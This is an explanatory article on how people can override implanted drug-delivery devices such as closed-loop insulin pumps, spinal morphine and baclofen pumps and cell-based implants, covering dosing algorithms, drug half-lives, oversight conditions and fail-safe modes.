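# Human override of implanted systems that dispense drugs automatically

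## The implants and how they decide on a dose

Implanted drug-delivery systems store a medicine inside the body and release it over months or years. Many release it at a rate that a clinician has set. Others use a sensor and an algorithm to measure the patient's condition and adjust the dose without human input, though most fully automatic designs have so far run only in animals. A human override is any action by a person that changes, blocks or ends what such a device would otherwise do.

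*Modeling Intraperitoneal Insulin Absorption in Patients with Type 1 Diabetes* describes a small hospital trial of one such system. The eight participants had type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body stops making the glucose-lowering hormone insulin, and had already had insulin pumps in their abdomens for an average of eight and a half years. For 48 hours, a glucose sensor under the skin sent readings to an algorithm, which adjusted the pump's background rate. The patients still programmed part of each mealtime dose by hand, but between meals, including overnight, the algorithm alone set the rate. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, a fall in blood glucose that can end in unconsciousness or death, and a sleeping person may not notice it coming. This raises the questions of who can stop the algorithm if it gets a dose wrong during the night, how they can do so, and whether stopping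 it would help.

### One dosing cycle

The loop in that trial consists of the sensor, the algorithm, the pump and the patient. The patient counts as a part because the sensor measures the body's response to each dose before the pump delivers the next.

A cycle begins when the sensor estimates glucose from the fluid between the cells under the skin. The algorithm compares the reading with a target. In the trial it was a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a type that engineers also use in thermostats and industrial plant. In its textbook form it computes

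rate = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

where e is the gap between measured and target glucose and the three K's are constants. The first term responds to how far glucose is from the target now, the second to how far and how long it has been off target, and the third to how fast it is moving. Suppose the sensor reads 9 mmol/L against a target of 6, and glucose is climbing. The first and third terms are both positive, and the pump speeds up. If the reading is 9 but falling quickly, the third term turns negative and may cancel the others. The pump then pushes insulin through a catheter into the peritoneal space, the cavity around the abdominal organs. The insulin passes into the blood and reaches the liver, glucose falls, and the sensor picks up the change.

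This is closed-loop control, in which a sensor reading automatically determines the next dose. In open-loop control, a person sets the rate in advance and the device keeps to it whatever the patient's state. The same eight people also spent 24 hours in open loop, with their pumps running their usual programme of basal and bolus insulin. A basal rate is the continuous background dose, and a bolus is a single extra dose, typically for a meal. The closed-loop phase was only partly automatic, because patients ordered 30% of each meal bolus themselves about 15 minutes before eating. Diabetes specialists call this a hybrid closed loop.

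### Delay and half-life

An electrical implant, such as a nerve stimulator, stops acting almost as soon as someone switches it off. A wireless command to release a drug can also end at once, but nobody can withdraw the dose it has already released, which persists until it diffuses away, binds, breaks down or clears. *Soft bioelectronics for wireless drug delivery* (Zhang, Sun and Yan, 2026) treats this as the central design problem of the field.

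A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of the drug present. For most drugs, the fraction left after time t is (1/2)^(t/h), where h is the half-life. A drug with a half-life of two hours is still at an eighth of its starting level six hours after the pump stops. Likewise, one half-life after someone changes the basal rate, the drug level has moved only halfway to its new plateau.

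The effect of a drug can also lag behind its level in the blood. In *Wirelessly Controlled Implantable System for On-demand and Pulsatile Insulin Administration*, Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2019) put a small magnetically driven pump under the skin of diabetic rats and released a single half-unit of insulin. Insulin in the blood peaked at 30 minutes, and glucose reached its lowest level at 75 minutes. Anyone who waited for the insulin peak before questioning the dose would have faced another 45 minutes of falling glucose that the pump could no longer prevent.

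How quickly insulin acts depends on where it is delivered. A dose of modern rapid-acting insulin under the skin begins to work after about 20 minutes and peaks between one and three hours, according to Oliver, Gehr and colleagues (2026) in *Continuous Intraperitoneal Insulin Infusion for People With Type 1 Diabetes*. Insulin released into the peritoneal space appears in the vein leading to the liver within a minute and reaches peak action after 15 minutes. That speed is the main engineering argument for implanting the pump, because insulin that an algorithm delivers under the skin always acts too late for a meal unless someone announces the meal in advance. The speed also means that an override to suspend the pump takes effect sooner, but a mistaken bolus leaves less time to notice the mistake and eat some sugar.

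### Pumps that follow a programme

Intrathecal pumps, which are in ordinary human use, treat severe pain and muscle spasm by delivering drugs such as morphine and baclofen into the fluid around the spinal cord. They are open loop and compute nothing about the patient. The *Prometra II Pump* entry in AccessGUDID, a US device database, lists one model as in commercial distribution. It describes a 20 mL reservoir under constant pressure, an electronically controlled valve that meters the flow, and a handheld external programmer that controls all functions, including dosing. The pump's one automatic response is a safety valve that shuts off the drug if flow becomes too high, as can happen in an MRI scanner. This valve responds to flow inside the pump, so a patient whose breathing slows on morphine still gets the programmed dose.

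Implanted insulin pumps have mostly worked the same way, although the idea of automating insulin delivery predates them. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* traces it to 1964, when Arnold Kadish used an on–off control to connect intravenous glucose readings to two syringe pumps, one holding insulin and the other glucose or the glucose-raising hormone glucagon. Ten years later, groups in Canada and Germany replaced the on–off control with a computed dose. The German machine went on sale in 1977 as the Biostator, but it was so large and complex that it was used mainly in research. Portable pumps were open-loop at first. In Paris in 1974, seven people carried one in a shoulder bag for up to five days, with a preset basal rate and a mealtime rate fifteen times higher.

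*Advancements in Insulin Pumps* reports that pilot trials of fully implanted pumps followed in the 1980s and that treatment began in 1989, chiefly in France. Medtronic's MIP 2007, which became the standard model, came into use in 2000. The surgeon places it in the abdominal wall with a catheter into the peritoneal space, and the patient sets basal rates and boluses on a handheld communicator. According to Oliver and colleagues, its 15 mL reservoir holds 6,000 units of concentrated insulin and is refilled through the skin every six weeks, its battery should last seven years, and it costs around €30,000.

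The French regulator ANSM reported in *Information destinée aux réseau EVADIAC et aux centres implanteurs de la pompe* (2020) that Medtronic would stop producing the pump by the end of that year because it could not reliably obtain components. The remaining stock was only for people who already had one and needed a replacement. The Fédération Française des Diabétiques counted about 250 people in France who depended on the pump (*Arrêt de production de la pompe à insuline implantable MiniMed 2007D*). HCPLive (2026) reported in February that the older pumps remain in limited use in Europe. Oliver and colleagues, writing in July, still describe certified implanting centres in France and the Netherlands and a new generation of pump with a larger reservoir.

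Closed-loop control of peritoneal insulin has been tested only in short, supervised studies. Besides the eight-person trial, Oliver and colleagues describe a pilot in which ten adults each spent two 24-hour visits in a clinic, one with peritoneal insulin and one with insulin under the skin. Nobody announced the three meals to the algorithm, and it kept glucose in range for longer by the peritoneal route. Testing ten people for a day each provides weak evidence for a device meant to run for seven years, and very little information about rare failures. Portal Diabetes (2026), an Indiana company, wants to build a commercial implant that works this way, without users having to announce meals or exercise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given its pump a "breakthrough" designation, which brings faster access to the agency's reviewers but is not an approval. Trials of the pump with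 the company's own insulin should start around the end of 2027. As of February 2026, the pump was not available in the United States even for research use.

### Devices that close the loop

The automated systems that people use in daily life are worn on the body. Automated insulin delivery combines a glucose sensor, an algorithm and an external pump, and the American Diabetes Association names it the preferred way to give insulin in type 1 diabetes in its 2026 standards of care. The pump maker PharmaSens's release *Data Published in Journal of Diabetes Science and Technology from First-in-Human Study* (2026) puts the number of users at 1.5 million, out of 11 million people in Europe and the United States on intensive insulin treatment.

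Many of these systems are hybrids, in which the user announces meals, but fully closed versions exist in trials. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* reports a trial in which participants had one to two hours of training and then spent eight weeks on a pump controlled only by the algorithm, with no meal boluses or carbohydrate entries. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pump, began enrolling up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes in 2026 for the trial meant to support approval of a similar system, which it plans to launch in 2028. Unlike someone with an implant, the owner of a worn pump can override it by pulling it off.

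Closed-loop drug implants are experimental outside diabetes, and some of the most complete designs are for epilepsy. Zhang and colleagues describe a seizure-rescue device that Joo and colleagues published in 2021. Electronics worn by the patient monitor the brain's electrical activity. When they detect a seizure, they wirelessly power a soft implant, where electrolysis forces the sedative diazepam out of a reservoir. Detecting seizures outside the body keeps the implant small and allows the system to be disabled by removing the worn part.

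*A wireless and battery-less implant for multimodal closed-loop neuromodulation in small animals* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) describes an implant, placed under the skin of an animal's back, that records brain waves, muscle activity and body temperature. It runs a compressed deep-learning model on its own chip rather than on an outside computer. In recordings that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, a seizure score computed from the signals triggers the release of midazolam, another sedative. The implant has no battery and receives power wirelessly, so recording, computing and drug release must share a small supply. It has run only in small animals, and Zhang and colleagues expect the power link to be less efficient in people because the implant would sit deeper.

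The harm from a false alarm depends partly on where the drug is delivered. The commentary *Therapeutic Seizure Monitoring* (2025) discusses another experimental device, which delivers antiseizure drug directly, at about a thousandth of the dose used in approaches that imitate current treatment. An unnecessary dose that small should be far easier to tolerate than a full rescue dose, which strengthens the case for letting a device act without approval.

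In *Design and Simulation of Lamotrigine Intermittent Release from a Subcutaneous Implant*, Arsenović, Budak and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which a sensor would measure the level of lamotrigine, an epilepsy medicine, and the implant would release more when the level is low. That system exists as a design and a simulation. Implants that release naloxone to reverse an opioid overdose and implants whose living cells make the drug are also experimental.

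### What "AI" means in these devices

People apply the term to several different things. The simplest are fixed rules. The rat pump that Lee and colleagues built is controlled by a phone app, which enforces three limits: a minimum interval between doses, a maximum single dose and a maximum daily total. With the interval set at ten minutes, the researchers requested insulin at 0, 10, 15 and 20 minutes. The app rejected the third request and displayed an error. A PID controller with constant settings is more elaborate but also counts as a fixed rule, because the same history of readings always produces the same dose.

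The ten-person peritoneal pilot study used model predictive control, which forecasts glucose using a mathematical model of how it responds to insulin. At each step, the algorithm simulates the next few hours under different dosing plans, picks the best plan, delivers only its first dose, and then repeats the calculation with a new glucose reading.

An adaptive algorithm keeps revising its own settings from the patient's data, such as its estimate of how strongly this person responds to a unit of insulin. Paci, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Smart closed-loop drug delivery systems*, see this as the main promise of AI in the field, since such systems could learn and predict a patient's responses. A learned model gets its behaviour from training examples. The seizure detector in Ouyang's implant is one, and Insulet describes its new algorithm as trained on real and simulated patient data. Opacity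 and change over time are separate problems, because a learned model may stay unchanged after it leaves the factory, while a very simple controller may adapt every day.

Learned and forecasting models both make it harder to judge when to step in. With a fixed rule, a person can work out what the device should do and compare that with what it does. This is already harder with PID control, because the rate depends on past errors as well as the current reading. With a learned or forecasting model, the comparison may be impossible. A dose that looks too large for the current reading could be a fault or the right response to a rise that has not happened yet, and the patient sees the same display either way. Zhang and colleagues want predictive control because simple thresholds are inadequate for human diabetes, but the further ahead an algorithm looks, the harder it is for the patient to check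 its doses.

Someone who has worn a device for a year has a sense of what is normal, but that sense can become wrong if the device adapts its settings without any outward sign. Bellucci (2026), in *Intelligent and Energy-Autonomous Wearable and Implantable Biosensors*, notes that learning on the device is difficult to verify safely when the sensor drifts. Suppose a glucose sensor reads slightly higher each week. An adapting algorithm could treat the excess as a growing need for insulin and raise the dose, and each increase would look reasonable given the displayed glucose. The owner would have to doubt the sensor and test a drop of blood to catch the error. Fixed dose limits on the algorithm would reduce the harm but would not reveal the cause.

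Often the patient has no displayed reading to question. Implants for epilepsy can detect impending attacks and missed medication. But in *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy*, Goldblum, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that these implants cannot report this to the patient in real time, a limitation they consider common to most medical devices. The patient then has only symptoms to go by, and the symptoms of a wrong dose appear after the drug is already in the body.

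## What counts as an override

Overrides include tapping "accept" on a phone and surgically removing an implant from someone's abdomen. They differ in how they affect the next dose and in whether the person can undo them.

Wearers of automated insulin systems have the widest choice. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a general framework for human oversight and apply it to these systems, among others. They say the wearer can accept a suggested dose, give a manual bolus instead, set a temporary target, suspend the pump or disable the automation. They also list checking glucose with a finger-prick, but this is not an override because it informs the wearer without changing the next dose.

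Patients with an implanted spinal pump have limited control over it. Medtronic (2018) describes a paired handset that lets patients give themselves extra doses once a clinician has programmed the pump to allow them. Clinicians make other changes with a tablet. According to Medtronic's programming guide, the tablet's software can cancel a bolus in progress or shut the pump down permanently.

| Kind | What the person does | Example | Can the person undo it? |
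|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts a dose that the device will not give otherwise | An insulin pump wearer confirms a suggested mealtime bolus | Only until delivery |
| Veto | Cancels a dose that the device will give otherwise | The wearer of an experimental naloxone implant cancels a false alarm | Yes, by giving the dose later |
| Change of target or limit | Gives the algorithm a new goal or cap and leaves it running | An insulin pump wearer raises the glucose target before exercise | Yes, for later doses |
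| Extra bolus | Adds a dose that the device had not planned | A patient requests more morphine from a spinal pump | Not once the drug is in the body |
| Suspension | Pauses delivery for a while | An insulin pump wearer pauses the pump when glucose is low | Yes |
| Manual takeover | Turns off the algorithm and sets the doses | An insulin pump wearer returns to a preset basal rate | Yes |
| Shutdown | Ends delivery with no plan to resume | A clinician permanently shuts down a spinal pump | Not if the shutdown is permanent |
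| Removal | Takes the device out of the body | A surgeon retrieves a capsule of insulin-making cells | Only with another operation |

Approval and veto can look identical on a screen, but they differ when nobody answers. A device that needs approval then gives no dose, while a device that allows a veto gives the dose after the veto window, the time between its warning and its action. An unconscious patient would therefore receive the drug only from the device that allows a veto.

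Changing the target is the least visible kind of override, because the algorithm keeps dosing. In the PID formula, it changes e, the gap between measured and target glucose. With glucose at 7 mmol/L and a target of 6, e is +1 and the first term raises the insulin rate. If the wearer moves the target to 8 before a run, e becomes −1 and the same term lowers the rate. The other two terms also affect the rate, so the pump may not slow down immediately.

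A "stopped" pump can also still deliver some of the drug. Medtronic's *SynchroMed II 8637* (2016), the implant manual for its spinal pump, lists "minimum rate" and "stopped pump" as separate modes. The minimum rate is 0.048 mL a day, and a stopped pump may still leak up to 0.030 mL a day, which is 6% of the usual dose for someone who normally receives 0.5 mL a day. If treatment ends for an extended period, Medtronic advises running saline through the pump at the minimum rate, because a long stop could damage the system. A clinician who wants the drug stopped for months may therefore have to keep the pump running.

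### In the loop and on the loop

In *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025) distinguish two roles a person can have in controlling devices that stimulate the brain and nerves. The distinction also applies to devices that dispense drugs. With a human in the loop, the device has no control rule of its own, so a clinician, or the patient within narrow limits, looks at the symptoms and makes every change to the dose. With a human on the loop, the clinician sets the target, limits and basic rules, and the device adjusts the dose by itself while people monitor it and step in if necessary.

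The same person can be both in the loop and on the loop with one device on the same day. In the eight-person trial of implanted insulin pumps, patients were in the loop when they programmed part of each mealtime dose by hand, and on the loop overnight. A person who approves an action is always in the loop, while a person who vetoes or suspends one is on the loop and has to notice that something needs stopping.

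Marks and colleagues argue that automation lets the clinical team act less often but doesn't reduce its responsibility. Much of the team's work happens earlier instead. Their example is the RNS System, an implanted stimulator for epilepsy, which delivers at most five rounds of stimulation for each event it detects and stays within a daily maximum that the clinician can set. A dose limit on a drug implant would work the same way. It is an override set in advance, so it applies even when the patient is asleep and the clinic is closed, but whoever sets it has to guess what the patient will need.

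### What oversight is for

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person with a stop button is not enough alone.

Monitoring can be treated as a problem of detecting signals. The relevant information has to be available, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Monitoring with a worn glucose sensor can fail at any of these points. The sensor may lose its connection and supply no readings. It may sound an alarm that the owner has learned to sleep through. Or it may show a falsely low reading because the owner is lying on it. The alarm then wakes the owner, but the obvious response, eating sugar, is wrong.

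The person can intervene only if they have the skill, permission and willingness to act, and if an action that would address the risk is available at that moment.

Oversight can then reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank from least to most demanding. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes control when the automation fails or reaches the limits of what it can handle. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes an early bedside system that needed handover. It gave phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, by an on–off rule and kept 94.6% of readings within 20% of the target. But monitoring failures interrupted the automation in seven of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the measurements. Handover is comparatively easy at a bedside because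 trained staff are already in the room.

Errors are harder to detect because the device appears to be working. The person has to recognise a bad dose and decide whether to override it. For example, an insulin pump with a blocked tube may log every dose as delivered while the wearer's glucose climbs, and the wearer has to trust their thirst and nausea over the log.

Synergy, the most demanding aim, means that the person and the device together do better than either would alone. It requires people to correct the device's mistakes and leave its good decisions alone. Someone who suspends insulin at every unexpected dose will catch the occasional error but also cause a lot of high glucose by stopping doses that were needed. A record of successful interventions cannot establish synergy because it leaves out the overrides that made things worse.

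These aims require different equipment. A clear alarm and a manual mode may be enough for handover. Error detection also needs an independent source of information, such as a finger-prick test or a symptom the patient can feel. A sealed implant with no display does little to support either aim, even if it has a good stop control.

Because some errors only appear over weeks, Gaube and colleagues add a slower layer of oversight. Clinicians review stored data, typically every quarter for insulin systems, and manufacturers look for faults across many users. These reviews could catch a slowly drifting sensor. A clinician who lowers a dose limit after such a review has also overridden the device, though too late to change any dose already given. Gaube and colleagues tested their framework, which came out of a research seminar, by filling in a template for four fields of use. This exercise can expose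 gaps in a plan, but it doesn't test whether following the plan reduces harm to patients.

### A test with five parts

The philosophical basis comes from an earlier paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, in which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective only with the causal power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. The overseer need only know enough to recognise the risk and choose an action.

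For an implant, causal power has to be split up, because the control and the pump are in different places. A person may press the button without affecting the pump, or know exactly what the pump should do and have no button. Time and permission, which Gaube and colleagues include among their preconditions, need separate places too. That gives five conditions for a usable override:

1. The person knows that something is wrong.
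2. The person can reach the control and operate it.
3. There is enough time left for the action to help.
4. The person is entitled to act.
5. The action produces an effect on the device's dosing.

Self-control falls under the second condition. A person with severely low glucose may be holding the phone but too confused to use it. Good intentions don't count, since the test is whether an override is available, not whether someone will use it wisely. Who is entitled to override is a large, separate subject, because the patient, the clinician and a bystander may all have different claims.

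A patient who fails any one of the conditions has no usable override. For example, a spinal pump may be delivering too much morphine exactly as programmed. The pump has a critical alarm, a three-second two-tone sound, and Medtronic's *Shutdown procedure for an activated alarm with the CT900 programming tablet* lists four causes for it: an empty reservoir, the end of the pump's service life, a stalled motor, and a shutdown lasting more than 48 hours. Slow breathing does not set off the alarm because all four causes concern the pump, so the patient fails the first condition unless somebody is watching.

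A relative who does notice will probably not meet the second condition, because reprogramming the pump requires a tablet and a paired communicator, which a clinician has to hold steady over the implant until the software confirms success.

The third condition can be written as a sum. An override is in time if

time to notice + time to act + time to take effect < time until harm

Felippe and colleagues report that bedside clinicians who adjust blood-pressure drugs by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond to a fall in pressure, and that a change to a noradrenaline infusion takes another three to five minutes to work. Even with staff and equipment in place, at least five to seven minutes pass before the patient benefits. For someone at home with an implant, waking up, finding the control or reaching a hospital adds to that delay.

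### Why stopping does not recall a dose

The last term of that sum is very small for an electrical stimulator. A patient with an RNS System can suspend treatment by holding a magnet within an inch of the implant, unless the clinician has disabled that feature, and treatment resumes when the patient moves the magnet away. Marks and colleagues call the movement of drugs through the body "sluggish by comparison". They add that the benefits of stimulation can take weeks or months to appear in conditions such as depression and epilepsy, so symptoms may not change quickly even when the dose does.

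For a drug, suspension affects only later doses, and the half-life sets how quickly the rest clears:

fraction left = 2^(−t/half-life)

where t is the time since delivery stopped. Suppose a drug has a half-life of 60 minutes and the patient suspends the pump. Thirty minutes later the fraction left is 2^(−0.5), or about 71%.

Turned round, the formula gives the wait until the patient is out of danger:

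wait = half-life × log₂(current level ÷ highest safe level)

After dosing stops, the same drug takes about 35 minutes to fall to the highest safe level if it starts at one and a half times that level, and about 95 minutes if it starts at three times that level. An early override therefore both prevents further doses and leaves less excess drug to clear.

Both formulas assume that delivery has stopped completely and that the drug has finished spreading from the release site. The first assumption is false if the pump leaks while stopped. A large dose under the skin violates the second because the drug keeps entering the blood after the pump stops, and its level there may rise before it falls.

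The release mechanism determines whether a person can stop a dose partway through. A pump can halt in the middle of a bolus. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an implant whose reservoirs open when an electric current corrodes a thin gate. Each gate is effectively single-use and can't be closed again, so a person can then only choose whether to open the next one. The size of each reservoir limits the dose, so the designer has to decide the most drug a single error can release before the surgeon implants the device.

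For most drugs, the only way to act on a dose already in the body is to give an antidote or another treatment that opposes its effect. Sugar or glucagon counters insulin, and naloxone counters morphine. None of these removes the original drug, and naloxone can wear off before a long-acting opioid does, so the overdose can return. Flumazenil reverses sedatives such as midazolam, but it can cause seizures in people with epilepsy, including those whose implant released the sedative to stop a seizure.

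Drugs in the spinal fluid are an exception, because a doctor can remove some of the dose. A surgeon's lecture, The Neurosurgical Atlas' *Grand Rounds-Troubleshooting the Synchromed Infusion Pump*, recommends putting a needle into the pump's catheter access port and withdrawing fluid from the catheter tip, where the drug is most concentrated. The speaker calls this by far the most effective treatment for an overdose and says it can wake the patient. This is one expert's clinical experience rather than a trial, but it shows that an antidote is not always the only remedy.

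Giving an antidote is not an override under the definition used here, because it treats the patient without directly changing how the device doses. A closed-loop device can then counteract the treatment. If a person with low glucose eats sugar, for example, the sensor registers the rise and the algorithm may respond with more insulin. Suspending the pump as well prevents this.

### A stop button on a disconnected phone

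Suppose an insulin pump takes its commands from a phone app, and the Bluetooth link has dropped. The wearer sees on a finger-prick test that their glucose is falling, opens the app in good time and presses "suspend". The first four conditions hold, but the pump never receives the command and continues to deliver insulin.

If the wearer presses the stop button in a phone app while the phone is disconnected from the insulin pump, no override has taken place. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to let someone influence a system "pseudo-options", and one of their examples is a malfunctioning stop button. The button on the phone can do more harm than having no button at all. If the app displays "suspended" as soon as the wearer presses it, the wearer may put the phone down and go back to sleep. Without the false message, they might have pulled the pump off. The command could also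 arrive late, when the phone reconnects, and suspend insulin after glucose has already recovered.

Whether the press counts as an override therefore depends on what the pump does. The app should show a suspension only after the pump confirms it, and until then should tell the wearer that delivery may be continuing. Medtronic's programming guide for its spinal pump similarly warns that a poor link can leave programming incomplete or produce unintended settings, so the clinician must wait for confirmation.

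A second way to override the pump that does not depend on the phone would meet the fifth condition. A worn pump can have a button for this. An implant needs something that works through the skin. The stimulator's magnet is a precedent, but a drug implant would need its own evidence that a magnet stops the flow. The pump's fallback mode should cover what it does by itself when the link drops.

### Implants whose cells make the drug

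HOBIT, an experimental implant from Northwestern, Rice and Carnegie Mellon universities, is harder to classify because it has no dose to cancel. Northwestern University's *Implantable ‘living pharmacy’ produces multiple drugs inside the body* (2026) describes it as about the size of a folded stick of gum. Engineered cells in one chamber continuously produce three drugs: an antibody against HIV, a peptide similar to the diabetes hormone GLP-1, and leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. The implant also contains an oxygen generator, a battery, and electronics that regulate the oxygen and communicate wirelessly with equipment outside the body.

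Oxygen is the one thing in this design that a person could plausibly turn down. The title of the research paper, which Rice University's *Solving the oxygen problem in cell-based drug delivery* identifies, presents HOBIT as a platform for oxygenating encapsulated cells. *Electrocatalytic on-site oxygenation for transplanted cell-based-therapies* explains that in HOBIT's 2023 predecessor, which worked on the same principle, the electronics set the oxygen supply through the current or voltage, and the oxygen kept densely packed cells alive and producing. Northwestern's description mentions no valve between the cells and the body and no genetic switch for turning production off. Jonathan Rivnay, who co-led the project, says that such devices could "eventually" become programmable drug factories.

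The team's 30-day experiment in rats gives some idea of what would happen without oxygen. Rats with oxygenated implants had sustained blood levels of all three drugs. In those without oxygenation, the drugs with shorter half-lives became undetectable by day seven, and the longer-lasting ones declined steadily. At the end, about 65% of the cells in the oxygenated devices were still viable, compared with about 20% in the others.

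Judging from implants that never had the extra oxygen, cutting the oxygen would probably reduce HOBIT's output over days, though some cells might survive for weeks. A device that had been running normally might decline faster, because the team packed its cells about six times as densely as in conventional designs without oxygenation. Either way, this would be more like a slow shutdown than a suspension, since restoring the oxygen would not revive dead cells. It would also affect all three drugs together, so a patient who reacted badly to leptin could not stop it this way and keep receiving the HIV antibody.

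Other cell-based implants contain pancreatic islet cells, which release insulin when glucose rises. Because the cells themselves sense glucose and control the insulin dose, a clinician has no algorithm to adjust. These cells, too, need oxygen. *Dynamic and living devices for overcoming fibrosis of implanted biomaterials* reports month-long tests in diabetic mice, in which an oxygen-generating component largely restored cell survival and improved glucose control. But adjusting the oxygen supply would be a poor way to stop a dangerous dose of insulin, which can cause harm within hours.

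The remaining option is removal, which surgeons have already carried out in people. *Pancreatic tissue engineering* describes an early trial of βAir, a sealed chamber of donor islet cells that receives oxygen through a refillable port under the skin. Each participant had one or two devices, which the researchers retrieved after three to six months. The devices were safe in the trial but produced very little insulin and no significant metabolic benefit, so the trial provides no evidence about retrieving an implant in an emergency while its cells are producing too much.

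Removing HOBIT would meet the fifth condition, since the body would receive no more drug from it. Whether removal met the third condition would depend on how soon a surgeon could operate and which drug was causing the harm. If the antibody had a half-life of two weeks, a quarter of the amount in the patient at the time of the operation would still be there four weeks later.

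## What the device does when it fails or is stopped

When a drug implant fails, the patient may lose the drug as well as the automatic dosing. Depending on the drug, the result can be a few miserable days or death. The designer therefore has to decide before implantation what a faulty or interrupted pump will do until someone can attend to it.

Engineers have two broad approaches to device failure. A fail-safe device stops when it fails, on the assumption that stopping does no harm, as a gas boiler cuts off its gas supply when the flame goes out. A fail-operational device keeps working in a reduced form, as an airliner does when it loses an engine. A drug implant can use either approach in its fallback mode, which it enters when it detects a fault and stops closed-loop control. FDA guidance and an international (IEC) standard both address this mode.

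The safe state is the condition in which the device does the least harm, for a given drug and patient, until help arrives. Unlike a fallback mode, which is a feature of the device alone, it also depends on the patient. The safe state need not be "off", and some experimental naloxone implants release their drug by default.

Medtronic's *MRI Safety Guide* (2025) uses "safe state" more narrowly, for a setting that the SynchroMed II spinal pump may enter if interference from a scanner disturbs it. The pump then delivers 0.006 mL a day, below the 0.048 mL minimum in the company's 2016 manual, until a clinician reprograms it. Someone who normally receives 0.5 mL a day would get 1.2% of the usual dose. That may well be safest for a patient on morphine, but a patient on baclofen could need intensive care within days.

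### Baclofen

Baclofen treats spasticity, the stiff and jerking muscle contractions that can follow a spinal cord injury or accompany multiple sclerosis and cerebral palsy. It activates GABA-B receptors, which the nervous system uses to damp the activity of nerve cells. *Lost in Transition*, a case study of withdrawal from baclofen tablets, attributes the syndrome to the loss of this constant damping, which leaves the nerve cells overexcitable. The spasticity then returns worse than before. Rigid muscles generate heat and begin to break down (rhabdomyolysis), and the debris can shut down the kidneys. Symptoms usually appear one to three days after people stop the tablets, but they can start within a few hours when a spinal pump stops.

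*2002 Safety Alert* (Coffey, 2002), a letter to doctors from the medical director of Medtronic's drug-delivery business, announced a boxed warning for spinal baclofen, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. Abrupt discontinuation, "regardless of the cause", had led to high fever, an altered mental state, rebound spasticity and rigidity, and in rare cases to muscle breakdown, multiple organ failure and death. Medtronic had learned of 27 cases of withdrawal in the drug's first nine years on the market, and six of those patients had died. *Intrathecal baclofen withdrawal syndrome* (Mohammed and Hussain, 2004) describes a 24-year-old man with cerebral palsy who developed a dangerously high temperature, abnormal clotting throughout his body, muscle breakdown and kidney failure.

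Six deaths in 27 reports show that stopping a baclofen pump can't be assumed harmless. The risk of death can't be calculated from these reports, because nobody counted the interruptions that went unreported and doctors are more likely to report the worst cases.

Coffey's list of common causes includes a nearly empty reservoir, the end of the battery's life and, above all, catheter problems, especially disconnection. A pump with a disconnected catheter may run normally while the drug leaks into the wrong tissue. Because the pump detects no fault, it doesn't enter a fallback mode, and the patient or a carer has to recognise the early symptoms: itching, tingling, low blood pressure and the return of stiffness. Under the boxed warning, doctors should take particular care with patients who have difficulty communicating.

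Even in hospital, staff can miss baclofen withdrawal. According to the review *Baclofen for Spasticity in Multiple Sclerosis*, withdrawal routinely resembles sepsis, meningitis and several drug reactions, and experts consider this confusion a major contributor to avoidable deaths. An emergency doctor who sees fever and confusion and does not know about the pump may give antibiotics while the withdrawal gets worse.

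The main treatment for withdrawal is to restart spinal baclofen at or near the previous dose. If that takes time, doctors can give baclofen by mouth or feeding tube, and can also give benzodiazepines, which are sedatives that strengthen the same inhibitory system through a different receptor. Coffey warned against relying on oral baclofen alone.

Too much baclofen causes drowsiness, slow breathing, seizures and eventually coma, and it has no specific antidote. Medtronic's *Emergency procedure for baclofen injection overdose* tells staff to support breathing, with a ventilator if necessary, and to empty the pump's reservoir. Unless there is a reason not to, staff are also told to withdraw 30–40 mL of spinal fluid, about a fifth to a quarter of an adult's roughly 150 mL, by lumbar puncture or through the pump's catheter access port.

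Emptying the reservoir also cuts off the patient's supply. A patient treated for an overdose could be in withdrawal within a day, so the team has to plan the restart while it is still treating the overdose. If a baclofen pump loses its sensor or its algorithm, the most defensible default is to continue at a rate that a clinician has already found safe, under a firm upper limit. Stopping makes sense only when there is reason to think the pump itself is delivering too much.

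### Morphine, insulin and treprostinil

The safe state depends on the drug as well as the pump. The FDA's *Prometra Programmable Infusion Pump System* describes a spinal pump that the agency has approved for morphine and for baclofen, since 2022 in patients as young as 12. The *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2019) from Flowonix, the pump's manufacturer, describes what happens when either drug suddenly stops. Patients on morphine may have chills, sweating, muscle pain, vomiting, diarrhoea and a faster heart rate, as well as their original pain. The notice mentions organ failure and death only for baclofen.

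Too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing, whereas withdrawal is usually survivable, so a fail-safe shutdown is easier to defend. But vomiting and diarrhoea from withdrawal can endanger a frail patient. Tolerance also fades during a long interruption, so a rate that was safe last week may now be an overdose, and a pump that has been off for days should not simply resume its old programme.

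Flowonix issued the notice because its pumps could stop when they should not. They contain a watchdog, a timer that software must keep resetting to show that it is still running. If the timer runs out, the pump shuts down. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Prometra Programmable Infusion Pump System, Prometra Clinician Programmer* (2019) attributes a rise in such shutdowns to a defect in one version of the software on clinicians' programmers. The defect took effect when a clinician ordered a temporary bolus on a pump following a variable schedule. The pump shut down only after the bolus ended, up to 72 hours later, when the patient had probably gone home.

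The pump then gave a single beep instead of the three long beeps every 30 minutes described in its instructions. Flowonix conceded that patients were unlikely to notice just one. A surgeon would also have to remove the pump. The watchdog's response could protect a morphine patient from runaway software, but it leaves a baclofen patient without the drug and perhaps without a warning.

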